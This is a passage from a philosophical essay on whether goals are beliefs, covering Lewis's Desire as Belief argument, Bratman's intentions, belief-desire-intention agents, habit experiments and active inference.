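2. Learning that A is true doesn't change the desirability of A. Her assessment of how good things would be if A were true already assumed that A was true. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
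3. It follows that her credence that A is good must be the same before and after she learns A. In other words, "A is good" must be probabilistically independent of A.
4. This independence must hold for every set of credences she could come to have. But ordinary learning can destroy it.

Suppose that Nora doesn't know whether her local library will start opening on Sundays. She also doesn't know whether it would be good if it did, since it might have to close on another day. She considers the four possible cases equally likely. A colleague who has read the plans then tells her that at least one of two things is true: the library will open on Sundays, or it would be good if it did.

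| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, and opening is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Opens, and opening is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Stays closed, and opening would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Stays closed, and opening would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the conversation, Nora's credence that Sunday opening is good is 1/2, both overall and on the assumption that the library will open. Afterwards her overall credence is 2/3, but her credence on that assumption is still 1/2. According to Desire as Belief, the desirability of Sunday opening is now 2/3. If she then learns that the library will open, its desirability must fall to 1/2, which contradicts Invariance.

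A different remark would have separated the two numbers in the other direction. If the colleague had said only that the library would not both open and be right to do so, Nora's credence that opening is good would have fallen to 1/3, and her credence in the same claim on the assumption that the library opens would have fallen to 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weaker versions of the thesis, on which desire only approximates belief or is proportional to it, fail because the gap between the two numbers can be large and can go in either direction.

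Lewis's original proof used evidence that shifts a person's credences without making her certain of anything. Hájek and Pettit explain that the credence that A is good then changes as a linear function of the shift, while the desirability of A changes as a ratio of two linear functions. Except in trivial cases, some shift will make the two differ.

### Which assumption to give up

Even if the theorem is sound, it settles less about motivation than Lewis hoped. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that Desire as Belief is a claim about what rationality requires. A Humean can accept that rational people want what they believe to be good, so long as the belief and the desire are separate states. Smith allows that rationality may require some beliefs and desires to occur together. An anti-Humean need not accept Lewis's exact equation to think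 that beliefs about the good motivate people.

In 1989, Huw Price gave up the equation and proposed that the desirability of A should match the credence that A is good *on the assumption that A is true*. In Nora's case that credence is 1/2 both before and after her colleague speaks, so the conflict disappears. Lewis answered that such a thesis implies that there is something every rational person necessarily desires. He granted that this was a form of anti-Humeanism, but not the right one.

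Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, also dropped the equation and replaced it with the claim that a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. Suppose Nora thinks that if the library opens on Sundays, there is a 0.2 chance that things will be good to degree 10 and a 0.8 chance that they will be good to degree 5. Her desire for Sunday opening should then have strength 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Her beliefs about goodness determine this desire, though no single credence equals it. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept the claim. They would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good things are.

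Another reason to prefer degrees of goodness is unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so under Desire as Belief the desirability of saving her is almost 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but no credence can be nearly 2. If six friends were in the water, the thesis would limit our credence that it is good to save any one of them to about 1/6. This objection seems to me more damaging to the simple thesis than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on Invariance.

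Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek describe three other ways for an anti-Humean to avoid Lewis's refutation in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). She could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it is evidence for. This drops the measure of desirability that Lewis used. She could say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents, which drops the assumption that the thesis has to hold for people who update their credences perfectly. Or she could deny that decision theory can express her view. The causal version avoids Lewis's proof, but it doesn't avoid the problem of Ann and Bob, since saving two friends still does about twice as much good as saving one.

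Hájek and Pettit drop the assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the person's state of mind. Suppose that when Nora calls Sunday opening good, she means that she approves of it. When her credences change, her attitudes and what she means by "good" may change too. Lewis's proof compares her credence in one fixed proposition at two times, so it no longer applies.

Lewis foresaw this proposal and thought it too easy, since for almost any desire we can find a proposition the person believes to the same degree. The proposal also makes disagreement puzzling, because if Nora says that Sunday opening is good and her neighbour denies it, they would only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who expect others to think as they do will treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone is mistaken. They find the proposal more natural for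 "right" than for "good", because many philosophers already hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results as judged by the agent.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, question whether the kind of learning in Lewis's proof has to occur. They separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good, and suppose that a person's credence in any combination of the two is the product of her credences in each. Learning facts about what happens then never changes her credences about what is good, and Desire as Belief is consistent with Invariance. The colleague's remark to Nora creates a conflict because it mixes the two kinds of fact.

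But people often take facts as evidence about value. If Nora trusts the library's managers, learning that they have decided to open on Sundays will make her more confident that it is a good idea. Bradley and List accept that such cases occur, and argue that Invariance is implausible in them, since we should expect her evaluation to change when she learns something relevant to it. On their view, nobody can accept Desire as Belief, Invariance and correlations between fact and value all together, but nobody has a good reason to. Humeans can reject the first, and their opponents can reject either of the others.

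Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance outright. They follow Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Lewis used, in measuring desirability by how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose Nora would be 10 units better off if the library opened on Sundays, and getting no news has a desirability of zero. If her credence that the library will open is 0.5, the news that it will has a desirability of 5 and the news that it won't has a desirability of −5. If her credence is 0.99, those values are 0.1 and −9.9. The desirability of Sunday opening therefore shrinks towards zero as she becomes sure of it.

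But the difference between the two outcomes stays at 10 throughout, and the numbers change only because the zero point moves. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that Nora's ranking of the outcomes needn't change. Someone who measured desirability from a fixed point could keep Invariance, and *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* reports that Jeffrey and James Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies it. Bradley and Stefánsson's argument shows that Lewis needed to defend his choice of scale, but I don't think it shows that no suitable scale exists.

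### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Lewis's opponent matches the strength of a desire to the strength of a belief. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Alex Gregory proposes instead that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. If you have lost your scarf and believe that this gives you a reason to buy another, then on his view you want to buy one. Reasons can be strong or weak, so a person can be certain that she has a weak reason to do something and want only slightly to do it. Gregory leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion, but his view doesn't limit goodness to two levels, the limit that caused the problem with Ann and Bob.

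The view that some beliefs are desires would resolve a long-standing puzzle. It seems that moral judgements are beliefs, that they can motivate us, and that only desires can motivate us. If some beliefs are desires, all three claims can be true. The view would also explain why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you will probably think about the food, the sights and the weather, all of which are possible reasons to go.

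Gregory answers the objection that hunger seems to be a desire but not a belief by separating the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they aren't hungry, and someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting to eat. Usually we want to eat because we believe our hunger is a reason to eat, and Gregory holds that this belief is the same mental state as the desire.

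Gregory also has to explain why people sometimes don't do what they believe they have reason to do. Sally knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she keeps smoking. Gregory replies that she does want to stop, which is why her situation is frustrating, but she lacks motivation. Desire can produce motivation, as beer can produce drunkenness, but neither always does. The opposite case is Amy, a heroin addict who craves the drug although she believes she has very little reason to take it. She may have a weak desire that motivates her far too strongly, or she may be driven by something more primitive than a desire. Gregory suggests that animals may also have such drives instead of desires, if they have no beliefs about reasons.

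Gregory's view handles some cases better than Scanlon's. Gregory saw a trailer that made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but reviews and friends had convinced him it was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked dull to him, but he had heard it was excellent and went out of his way to see it. In both cases his desire followed his belief about the film rather than how the film appeared to him.

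The appeal to drives has a drawback if we are interested in goals in the broad sense. An addict like Amy may borrow money, find a dealer and try another if the first has nothing to sell. She has the goal of getting the drug, by the same test we applied to Radio Man, who goes out to buy batteries when his radio is dead. A cat that tries the window when it finds the door shut probably has a goal too. If Gregory is right that such states aren't desires, his theory explains only some goals as beliefs, and the others still combine with beliefs to produce action in the usual way.

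### Reducing the rest

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, argues that all practical states are beliefs, and that deciding what to do is a special way of working out what one will do. For example, a woman who has usually looked after her health has evidence that she will go on doing so. She concludes from this that she will act to stay healthy, and on Ratoff's view that conclusion is her intention. She then chooses a means by inferring which of her actions would be the most likely causes of that result. Ratoff's main reason for accepting the theory is its simplicity, which Humeans also claim as a virtue of their theory.

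One difficulty is that people predict many things about themselves that they don't intend. A man may know from experience that he will offend his host at a party, but this gives him no reason to do so. Ratoff answers that evidence about a future action counts as a reason only if it indicates that the person will, because of that evidence, pursue some outcome as an end or take a means to one. The man's record of rudeness doesn't qualify, because he doesn't offend people as an end or as a means to one.

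This answer avoids an absurd result, but it does so by singling out beliefs that concern the person's ends and the means to them, and that help bring about what they predict. So even on the most thorough reduction, some beliefs do what goals do in other theories.

The same is true of beliefs about what is good. Suppose Maria is unsure how much Thursday's meeting matters and thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 or 40, so its expected value is 25. Her credence that the room will be free is 0.95. Turning up without a booking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 25 = 23.75, and booking has an expected utility of 25 − 1 = 24, so she books. Her estimates of the meeting's value and the room's availability are now both beliefs, which she can revise in light of evidence. She has more reason to book if she becomes more confident that the meeting is important, and less if she becomes more confident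 that the room will be free.

A Humean might say that Maria still needs a desire to do what she believes is good, because without it her beliefs about the meeting's value wouldn't lead her to book anything. Anti-Humeans can compare this with reasoning. Someone who believes that the office is shut on Mondays, and that today is Monday, will conclude that it is shut today without needing a third belief that she should draw the conclusion. Perhaps a rational person likewise acts on a belief about what is good without needing a further desire. Whichever side is right about the need for a desire, Maria can't treat her two beliefs alike. Her belief that it would be good for the room to be free is a reason to book it, but she shouldn't send out invitations based on that belief alone.

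## Intentions, habits and states that both describe and direct

At noon, the man with the empty fridge decides to buy milk on his way home, then goes back to work and does nothing about it for five hours. He already wanted milk and knew where to buy it, so deciding seems to have put him in a further state. Philosophers call this state an intention, a commitment to a course of action. If an intention is a third kind of state, it may come between the belief-desire pair and the movement. Other states, including habits, seem to produce movement without involving the pair.

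### What an intention adds

Michael Bratman gave the main argument for treating intentions as a separate kind of state in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A person's desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with other desires, such as a desire to finish some work, and it may lose. A person who *intends* to play has settled the matter. Unless something unexpected happens, they will play when the time comes without weighing the alternatives again.

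An intention also affects what he thinks about in the meantime. It gives him new problems to solve, such as how to get to the court, and it rules out options that conflict with it, such as meeting a student at the same hour. Desires don't constrain one another in this way. A person can sensibly want both to play all afternoon and to work all afternoon, but it would be irrational to intend both while believing he can't do both.

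A Humean might reply that an intention is simply the desire that outweighed the others, together with a belief about how to satisfy it. But in another of Bratman's examples, no desire outweighs the others. He passes two bookshops on his way home and would be equally happy to stop at either. If he chooses one in the morning, he can plan the rest of his journey around it, though he wants to visit the other just as much as before. The Humean could say that only a belief has changed, since Bratman now expects to stop at the shop he chose. But Bratman points out that people can intend things they don't expect to do. He might intend to stop at the shop while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to ride straight home without thinking. This case is also awkward for Ratoff's view that an intention is a conclusion about what one will do.

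Bratman argues that people can also pursue a goal without intending to achieve it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, with a prize for hitting the target in either. If he is about to hit both targets, both machines shut down, so he knows he can't hit both. Because the targets are hard to hit, it makes sense to aim at each of them. If he intended to hit each, he would have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational. But he isn't being irrational, so Bratman concludes that he has neither intention, though he may intend to hit one or the other. Hitting each target is still a goal of his, because he adjusts his aim to bring it about.

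Intentions are useful partly because thinking takes time. Suppose a man plans to buy milk, and reconsidering the plan would take attention worth 0.5 to him. If he has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a plan worth 4 more, the expected gain is only 0.2, so he should keep his plan. If he hears that the shop has closed early, he is much more likely to find a better plan, so he should reconsider.

One worry about this account is that if intending to do something gave people an extra reason to do it, they could make foolish actions reasonable just by deciding on them. Bratman avoids this by holding that an intention affects which options a person considers but does not add to the merits of the chosen one.

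*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) summarises Bratman's view as a sequence in which beliefs and desires enable a person to form an intention, and the intention directly causes the action. That would make intentions closer to movement than either goals or beliefs. But like the goal of escaping a burning building, the intention to buy milk doesn't determine which way the man turns until it combines with a belief about where the shop is.

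### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists have used Bratman's account to design software agents. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey this work and describe the standard design as a loop. We can follow it with a robot that delivers parcels in an office building:

1. *Update beliefs.* The robot's sensors register that the lift isn't moving. A belief revision function compares this with what the robot already believes and removes the belief that the lift works.
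2. *Generate options.* From its beliefs and its current intentions, the robot produces a set of desires, such as taking a parcel to the third floor and recharging its battery. These needn't be consistent with one another.
3. *Filter.* The robot keeps the desires that it believes it can achieve and that are consistent with one another, and these become its intentions. It can't climb stairs, so it drops the delivery and keeps the recharging.
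4. *Execute.* The robot selects a plan for recharging and carries it out. Its actions change what its sensors detect, and the loop begins again.

In the second step, beliefs help produce desires, as Nagel thought they sometimes do in people. In the third, existing commitments limit what the robot will take on, as Bratman thought intentions do. In most of these systems, the programmer writes the plans in advance and the agent only chooses among them, whereas the belief-state planner described earlier works out its actions from probabilities and rewards. Some early systems, as Zuppiroli and colleagues explain, stored only simple facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". They treated plans as a special kind of belief about how to reach future states, which is close to what philosophers call a means-end belief.

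Agiollo and Omicini report that researchers now propose dozens of frameworks every year that combine this architecture with machine learning. Many recent agents rely on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. These agents often keep a written description of their situation instead of separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the model processes this description to choose an action. Agiollo and Omicini think that such text maps easily onto the beliefs in the standard loop. They also warn against the tendency to discard the three categories as unnecessary, which they call eliminativism, because they think engineers need the categories to design reliable agents.

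This is an argument about good engineering, and it doesn't show which states such an agent has. A line in the text such as "parcel, third floor" could be a record of where the parcel is or an instruction to take it there. As with Anscombe's shopping list, the words alone don't determine which. We would have to find out how the model uses them, and it might use them in both ways at once.

### The bee dance

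Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, describe and direct at the same time. When a honeybee finds nectar, it returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar, and the length of each run corresponds to the distance. Other bees then fly to that place. The dance is directive because its function is to send them there. It is also descriptive, because it can help the hive in the normal way only if the nectar is there.

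Millikan thinks that representations like the bee dance, which both describe and direct, are simpler than beliefs and desires and probably came first. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to analyse the dance as a belief ("there is nectar over there") joined to a command ("go there"). An animal with separate beliefs and desires also needs some way to combine them, since a belief about nectar is useless to it until it works out what to do. A bee that flies wherever the dance directs it doesn't need this ability.

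We can test whether something is one state or two by asking if its descriptive half can serve other goals. The woman's belief about the rain can, since it would help her win a bet as well as stay dry. If all a bee can do with a dance is follow it, there is no reason to divide the dance's message in two. But if bees compared the dance with their memory of the landscape, and stayed home when it pointed to the middle of a lake, they would be treating it more like information. James Gould reported in the 1980s that bees did ignore such dances, but a later experiment by Margaret Wray and colleagues found that bees followed them as readily as other dances.

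Millikan suggests that human intentions also both describe and direct. The man's intention to buy milk directs him to the shop, and it also describes where he will be at half past five, so he can arrange to meet a friend nearby. Bratman's cyclist can't rely on his intention to describe what he will do. Millikan could reply that describing his future is still one of its functions, since a thing can have a function it fails to perform. But a person's intention takes part in reasoning with many other states, so it can't be simple for the same reason as the dance.

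### The glass walkway

Tamar Gendler introduced another candidate in her article "Alief and Belief" (2008). Tourists at the Grand Canyon can walk out over the edge on a glass-floored bridge. They believe it is safe, or they wouldn't have paid to step onto it, but many tremble and hesitate. Gendler says they have an *alief*, a state with three parts: an impression of a long drop, a feeling of fear, and an urge to get off. The alief is automatic and persists alongside the belief that contradicts it.

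Smith could use this to answer one of Law's counterexamples, the people who feel sure they will fall from a high place although they can see that it is solid. If their state is an alief and not a belief, it isn't a counterexample to Smith's account of belief.

It is less clear that an alief is a single state. A window cleaner on a tall building may have the same impression of a long drop but feel no fear, and a tourist who has taken a sedative may stop trembling while the height looks just as great. If the parts can vary separately, we could explain the tourists' behaviour as a perception, an emotion and an urge in quick succession. Gendler could answer that in most people the parts have become so closely associated that one brings on the others, but then "alief" would name the association rather than a new kind of state that competes with belief and desire.

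Aliefs also explain only some of what the tourists do. A frightened tourist can tremble or freeze without any belief about how to achieve a goal, but to leave the bridge she has to know which end is closer and may have to find a way around the people behind her. Her fear has given her the goal of getting off, and she combines this goal with her beliefs in the usual way.

Another of Gendler's examples involves no fear. She had left for a trip without her wallet, so she borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in. She calls this an alief too, but most people would probably call it force of habit.

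### Two tests for a goal and a belief

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give a similar example. A professor, perhaps thinking about his research, heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards another door. They explain that, on most modern accounts, a habit is a response that the context triggers directly.

Psychologists have two ways to test whether an action depends on a goal and a means-end belief. Suppose a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing produces food. *Outcome devaluation* changes the goal, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full or by making it ill after it eats that food. *Contingency degradation* changes the belief. The food remains as attractive, but the experimenter delivers it at least as often when the rat doesn't press. An action that depends on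 both states should become less frequent in either test, while a habit should continue.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and made some ill after they ate the first food and others ill after they ate the second. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had earned with it pressed less than the others.

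This is good evidence because the design rules out two other explanations. Both groups had become ill after eating something, so feeling unwell can't explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing it led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned elsewhere about the food.

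In a 1990 paper, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this reasoning into criteria for when to explain an animal's behaviour by beliefs and desires. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the criteria as requiring experimental evidence that the action results from the rational interaction of a desire and an "instrumental belief", their term for a means-end belief. Behaviour that merely looks purposeful doesn't qualify. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, for example, a food bowl moved away from chicks when they approached it and came closer when they backed off. The chicks kept running towards it and reached the food only about 30 per cent of the time.

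Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that occasional success might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered by describing a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. They changed the arrangement so that pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so the food returned, and the pigeon began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, not led it to start pecking again.

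An animal can also fail a test for goal-directed behaviour while still pursuing a goal. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained while hungry to work for sugar water don't adjust their behaviour when they become thirsty, unless they have previously drunk it while thirsty. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same with food pellets. Making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Rats apparently have to learn from experience how good a food is when they are full or thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might mistake a rat's behaviour for a habit when the rat simply hadn't yet revised the value of its goal.

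Some evidence also suggests that the two tests depend on different parts of the brain. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of rats with damage to structures around the hippocampus. These rats still respond to outcome devaluation but not to contingency degradation. Apparently they can use a belief about what the lever does but can't revise it when the lever's effect changes.

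In 1982, Adams reported that practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others earn 500, and then devalued the food. The rats with less training pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but those with more training pressed just as much.

Dickinson has suggested that a highly trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and so stops believing that the food depends on pressing. If he is right, the rat may still dislike the food, but it has no belief connecting this dislike to the lever.

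### Attempts to create habits in people

By 2018, only one experiment had shown this effect of training in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed keys for snacks for three days went on pressing after they had eaten their fill of one snack, while people with one day of training cut back. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then tried five times to create habits through practice:

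| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Instructions announced a market crash |
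| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People could eat as much of one snack as they wanted |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less flexible. In the first, people reduced their responses by an average of 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and 2 per cent for the other, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if training had no effect on how people responded to the change in value than if it had one.

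de Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Their participants may have formed habits but had enough control to override them, or they may have needed far more practice. One diary study found that a new habit took 66 days to form on average. De Wit and colleagues also note that rats stay sensitive to an outcome's value, even after long training, if they could choose between two responses while they learned. Outside the laboratory, a field experiment found that people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

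Larger studies have confirmed the failure. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, repeated Tricomi's experiment in four laboratories with more than 300 people and found no significant effect of training. In exploratory analyses, they found that many people had not changed their behaviour even after brief training, especially those with high levels of stress and anxiety, and suggested that these people had formed habits very quickly.

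A simpler explanation is that some people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so someone full of M&Ms could keep pressing to have some later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this idea by replacing the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After the training, they told their 107 participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Most people promptly stopped working for gold. The group that adjusted less included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what we would expect if practice had created habits. Those who changed their behaviour less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship when they reanalysed the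 data from Pool and colleagues, and found no link with stress.

Behavior that looks habitual can also depend on a belief. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a task that researchers had used to demonstrate habits in people, and found that participants knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided their responses. Experimenters may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they underestimate what people know or misjudge what they want.

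Molinero and colleagues changed the belief instead of the goal. During training, people had a 0.6 chance of winning coins in any second when they responded to a shape on the screen, and no chance if they did nothing. In the test, responding still gave them a 0.6 chance, but doing nothing gave them 0.9, so responding now reduced their expected winnings. In the first of three experiments, 50 people practised with one shape four times as much as with another. Their response rate fell from 0.90 per second to 0.38 for the first shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the second. None of the three experiments found an effect of extra practice.

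The clearest evidence of habits comes from putting people under time pressure. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 28 people spent six days learning whether to telephone or cycle to each of four imaginary organisations. On the seventh day, they learned that the correct response had switched for two of the organisations. They then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. With less than half a second, they were right 89 per cent of the time for the organisations that had not switched but only 64 per cent for those that had. With slightly more time, they made the old response much less often. They knew the new rule but sometimes made the old response when they had only a fraction of a second to prepare, much as the professor did on his way to the closed door.

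The other experiment gave 29 people the same training but then devalued one of the outcomes, so that they had to withhold some of their responses. They managed this about 83 per cent of the time even when they had less than half a second, and more time didn't improve their accuracy. Some of their mistakes may not have come from habit. Over the six days, their knowledge of which organisation led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 per cent, and people who remembered less tended to distinguish less between outcomes that still had value and those that didn't. Rafei and colleagues note that the two experiments made different demands, since one required people to choose a new response and the other required them to withhold one.

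### Storing a single value

Computer scientists have a precise model of how practice could make an agent insensitive to changes in its goals and beliefs. Suppose an agent can press a left button, which delivers juice 80 per cent of the time, or a right button, which always delivers water. Juice has a utility of 10 and water has a utility of 6.

A *model-based* agent stores the probabilities and the utilities separately and multiplies them when it has to choose. It gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the left button and 1 × 6 = 6 for the right, so it presses the left. A *model-free* agent stores only one number for each button and adjusts it after each press:

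new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

After enough practice, its numbers will also be close to 8 and 6, and it will behave the same way. The difference appears only when something changes. Suppose the agent has drunk so much juice that more would have a utility of only 2. Or suppose juice is as good as ever, but the agent sees a notice that the left button now works only 20 per cent of the time.

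| Situation | Left button, model-based | Left button, model-free | Right button, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Juice is now worth 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Left button now works 20% of the time | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The model-based agent switches to water immediately in both cases. The model-free agent keeps pressing the left button until experience lowers its stored value enough. If juice is now worth 2, the value falls on average from 8 to 7.4, 6.8, 6.3 and then 5.8, so it takes about four presses to drop below 6. It also takes about four if the button has become unreliable instead. The agent cannot adjust to either change before pressing the button, because its stored value combines the belief and the goal into one number. A value of 8 could equally have come from a guaranteed reward of 8 or a 40 per cent chance of 20.

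This model also explains why Adams and Dickinson gave their rats no food during the test. Without rewards, the stored value for the left button falls to 7.2, 6.5 and then 5.8, whether or not the agent still wants juice. A model-free agent would therefore press as much for a devalued outcome as for a valued one, as Adams's highly trained rats did.

A stored value resembles a belief in that it estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the agent corrects it when it is wrong. But it also reflects what the agent wanted while it was learning, because what counts as a reward depends on that earlier goal. This is why it can go on favouring juice after the agent has had enough. Because of this dependence, a stored value is not clearly the kind of belief that anti-Humeans have in mind, even though it makes the agent choose an action without any separate desire.

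Stored values save effort because the agent only has to compare two numbers, while a planner may have to work through long chains of possible events. But they probably don't explain human habits. de Wit and colleagues describe studies that estimated how much people relied on each method in one task and then gave them a devaluation test. People who did more model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but the amount of model-free learning made no difference to how well they adjusted.

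The professor's mistake doesn't fit the model very well either. He turned towards the open door as soon as he noticed where he was going, whereas an agent with only stored values would probably have tried the closed one several more times. Practice may instead have joined his movements into a sequence he chooses as a whole. He wanted to reach his office and believed his usual walk would take him there, and he set off without using what he knew about the door.

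## Whether goals are a kind of prediction

A model-free agent merges a belief and a goal into one stored number. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think brains merge them far more thoroughly. On their theory, predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and the body, compares its predictions with the actual signals, and works to reduce the error. It can revise the prediction, as when someone realises a room is colder than she thought. It can also move the body until the signals match the prediction, which theorists call active inference.

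Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, give the example of a person who wants a morning coffee. Her brain predicts that she is drinking coffee. She isn't, so there is an error, and she removes it by making coffee. Her goal is a prediction that she doesn't revise. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote leading defenders of predictive processing as writing that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". This view is close to Worley's, and Demski's objections to Worley apply to it as well.

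### The handshake robot

A robot that shakes hands illustrates the idea. Its designers gave it a prediction of how a handshake would go and a single parameter that set how far it revised that prediction when it met a real hand. With the parameter low, the robot kept to its prediction and its handshake was forceful, while with the parameter high, it went along with whatever the other person did and its handshake was weak.

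Suppose, to simplify, that the robot predicts an up-and-down movement of 10 centimetres and its partner moves by only 4, an error of 6. With the parameter at 0.1, the robot lowers its prediction by 0.6, to 9.4, and pushes to make up the other 5.4. With the parameter at 0.9, it lowers its prediction to 4.6 and hardly pushes. It seems natural to say that the robot wants a vigorous handshake at the first setting and only expected one at the second.

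The corresponding quantity in theories of the brain is *precision*, an estimate of how reliable a prediction or a signal is. When a prediction has high precision compared with the incoming signals, the brain keeps the prediction and the body acts to make it true. Human body temperature has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C, so the brain treats its prediction of that temperature as very precise. A person who gets cold will therefore shiver or fetch a coat rather than come to expect a lower temperature. On this picture, direction of fit is a matter of degree, and a state could lie anywhere between a belief and a goal.

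### Forecasts and preferences

The robot can't plan. Later versions of active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, can compare plans before acting. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, set out the usual way of scoring them, in which a lower score is better:

score = −Σ Q(o) ln C(o) − information gain

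The sum runs over every observation o the agent might make. Q(o) is the agent's forecast, the probability that it will observe o if it follows the plan. C(o) is the probability of o under a second distribution, which represents the agent's preferences. The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the state of the world. If each state of the world produces a distinct observation, the score simplifies to Σ Q(o) ln (Q(o)/C(o)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from C, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

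Suppose an agent in a chilly house will observe either warmth, with a reward of 2, or cold, with a reward of 0. To turn these rewards into preferences, C, we raise e to the power of each reward and rescale the results to add up to 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, C is about 0.881 for warmth and 0.119 for cold. The agent forecasts that if it does nothing, the probability of warmth is only 0.3. Doing nothing scores 0.3 × ln (0.3/0.881) + 0.7 × ln (0.7/0.119), or about 0.92. The agent could also light an old stove that works 80 per cent of the time or turn on a new heater that works 99 per cent of the time.

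| Plan | Forecast of warmth | First part of the score | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Light the old stove | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Turn on the new heater | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The agent needs both of its probabilities for warmth, the forecast of 0.3 and the preference of 0.88. If it hears that a frost is coming, it should lower its forecast and keep its preferences the same. If it revised its preferences to fit the evidence, a few cold evenings would bring C down towards 0.3, and it would no longer have a reason to light the stove. If it raised its forecast to match its preferences, it would expect the house to warm up on its own, and again it would do nothing.

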